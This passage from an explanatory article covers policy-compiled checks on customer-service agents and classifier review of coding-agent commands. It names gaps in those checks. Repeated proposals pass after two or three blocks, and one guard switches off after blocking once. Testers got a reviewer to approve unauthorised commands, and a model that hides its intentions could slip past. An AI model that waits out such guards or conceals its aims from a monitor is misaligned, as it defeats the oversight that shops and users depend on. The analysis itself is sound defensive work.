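Auto mode and Auto-review apply general judgment about risk. A €120 refund isn't risky in that sense and is wrong only because the shop's policy forbids it. *Think Before You Act* and *POLICYGUIDE* both turn a company's written policy into checks that run while the agent works.

**JevAct.** *Think Before You Act* (2026) introduces a system that checks two kinds of step: write calls, and hand-offs, where the agent gives up or passes the customer to a person. Before deployment, an LLM reads the policy and writes yes/no questions, a rule for combining the answers, and ordinary code for anything that records can settle. For the shop, the code might be:

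```python
def check_refund(call, order):
    owed = order.paid_cents * 90 // 100        # less the 10% fee
    if call.refund_cents > owed:
        return ["The restocking fee has not been deducted"]
    return []
```

When the agent proposes a refund, this code runs first. A small model then answers the questions that depend on the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for a refund on this order. It outputs the probability of "yes" instead of text, and the system counts the answer as "no" only if that probability is 5% or less. If any check fails, the harness discards the call and returns the reason to the agent. The €120 refund would fail because of the fee, and the agent could then propose €108.

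The check on hand-offs looks for steps that the agent should have tried first. The instruction that mattered most told the compiling model not to count a condition as ruled out if nobody had discussed it. Without it, a phone company's step "enable roaming" looked settled even though nobody had asked whether the customer was travelling.

JevAct allows two revisions of a write call and one of a hand-off, then lets the next proposal through unchecked. An agent that kept proposing €120 would therefore succeed on its third attempt. The limit stops the check from blocking an agent forever, but a shop would do better to send the third attempt to a person.

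The researchers tested it on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service conversations, and counted a task as solved only if the agent solved it in all three runs. On the telecom tasks, all eight agents improved, by 16.9 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 39.5% to 80.7%, and the stronger Opus 5.5 from 74.6% to 82.5%. On the airline tasks, four of six agents improved and two got worse.

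Much of the benefit may come from plain code. In a single run of the airline tasks with GPT-4.1, the agent solved 50.0% alone, 57.1% with only the model's questions, 68.0% with only the code, and 72.0% with both. Flagging every write call once, right or wrong, didn't help GPT-4.1. It helped another agent, gpt-oss-120b, as much as the real check did, so that agent may simply have needed a second try.

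The telecom result disappeared when the researchers used a different model to play the customer. The compiled questions also miss mistakes that break no rule, because the questions describe the policy and not what the customer wanted. Of 101 incorrect calls that the researchers labelled, 42 broke no rule. For example, a refund for the wrong one of two eligible orders could pass.

**PolicyGuide.** Checking the final call is too late to help with a step that the agent should have taken earlier. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) turns the policy into a graph of the permitted conversation, with nodes such as "identify the customer", "check eligibility" and "get confirmation". Each time the customer writes, a verifier model works out how far the conversation has got and tells the agent the next unfinished step. Facts about eligibility count only if a tool has confirmed them, so a customer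 can't pass that step by claiming to be eligible.

The design also guards the write tools. The harness removes the first unauthorised write after each customer message and tells the agent what is missing. The guard then switches off until the next customer message, so an agent that ignored the advice and repeated the call could make the change. If the verifier fails, the conversation continues without it.

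Kang and colleagues counted the tasks that a GPT-5.4 agent solved in all four of four runs:

| Domain | Agent alone | With PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 61.4% |

The retail gain isn't statistically significant. Telecom gained the most, and its policy has by far the most steps that must happen in a fixed order. On a smaller set of telecom tasks, the agent's score rose from 25.0% to 32.5% when it was given the graph to follow by itself, and to 67.5% when the separate verifier kept track. Simulated customers who used persuasion to get forbidden changes succeeded in 8.7% of attempts with the verifier and 20.0% against the agent alone.

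PolicyGuide costs about $0.40 per conversation. The judge in JevAct costs less than $0.002 per airline task, not counting the agent's extra attempts.

### Better than a tired reviewer, with no guarantee

Anthropic justifies auto mode with its finding that the classifier catches far more dangerous commands than people clicking through prompts. But it warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and it recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. OpenAI also warns that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security, and its own testers got it to approve commands that the user hadn't authorised. OpenAI adds that Auto-review doesn't defend against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model might make a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox.

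Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for someone who had turned off every check, but arguably a step backwards for someone who reads each request carefully. The two positions are consistent because they compare the classifier with different levels of human review.

It is unclear how many people belong to the second group and how well they do. No study has tested careful reviewers of production changes on the same commands as the classifier. Even with the best of Hossain and colleagues' screens, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Anthropic's advice may still be right, because the person who runs a database knows things that aren't in any transcript, such as which copy customers are using. But no one has shown that this knowledge outweighs their lapses.

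The number of actions matters as much as the miss rate. Suppose again that 100 of every 100,000 requests are dangerous. Users who catch 13.6% let 86 through, and a reviewer that misses 17% lets 17 through, or between 9 and 30 given the size of Anthropic's sample. But auto mode also lets agents run for longer, and if an agent made five times as many requests as a result, about as many dangerous ones would get through as when users reviewed them.

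Neither company relies on the reviewer alone. OpenAI (2026) describes network rules that allow expected sites, block some others and require approval for unfamiliar ones. The company also logs prompts, approval decisions and tool results. When a security alert mentions Codex, another AI agent reads those logs to work out what the user asked for, and passes its analysis to the security team.

The same division would suit the shop. A model can review the coding agent's commands, which are numerous and mostly easy to undo in a sandbox. Refunds are fewer and harder to reverse, so a person could review them, after compiled checks have sent any proposal with a wrong amount back to the support agent.
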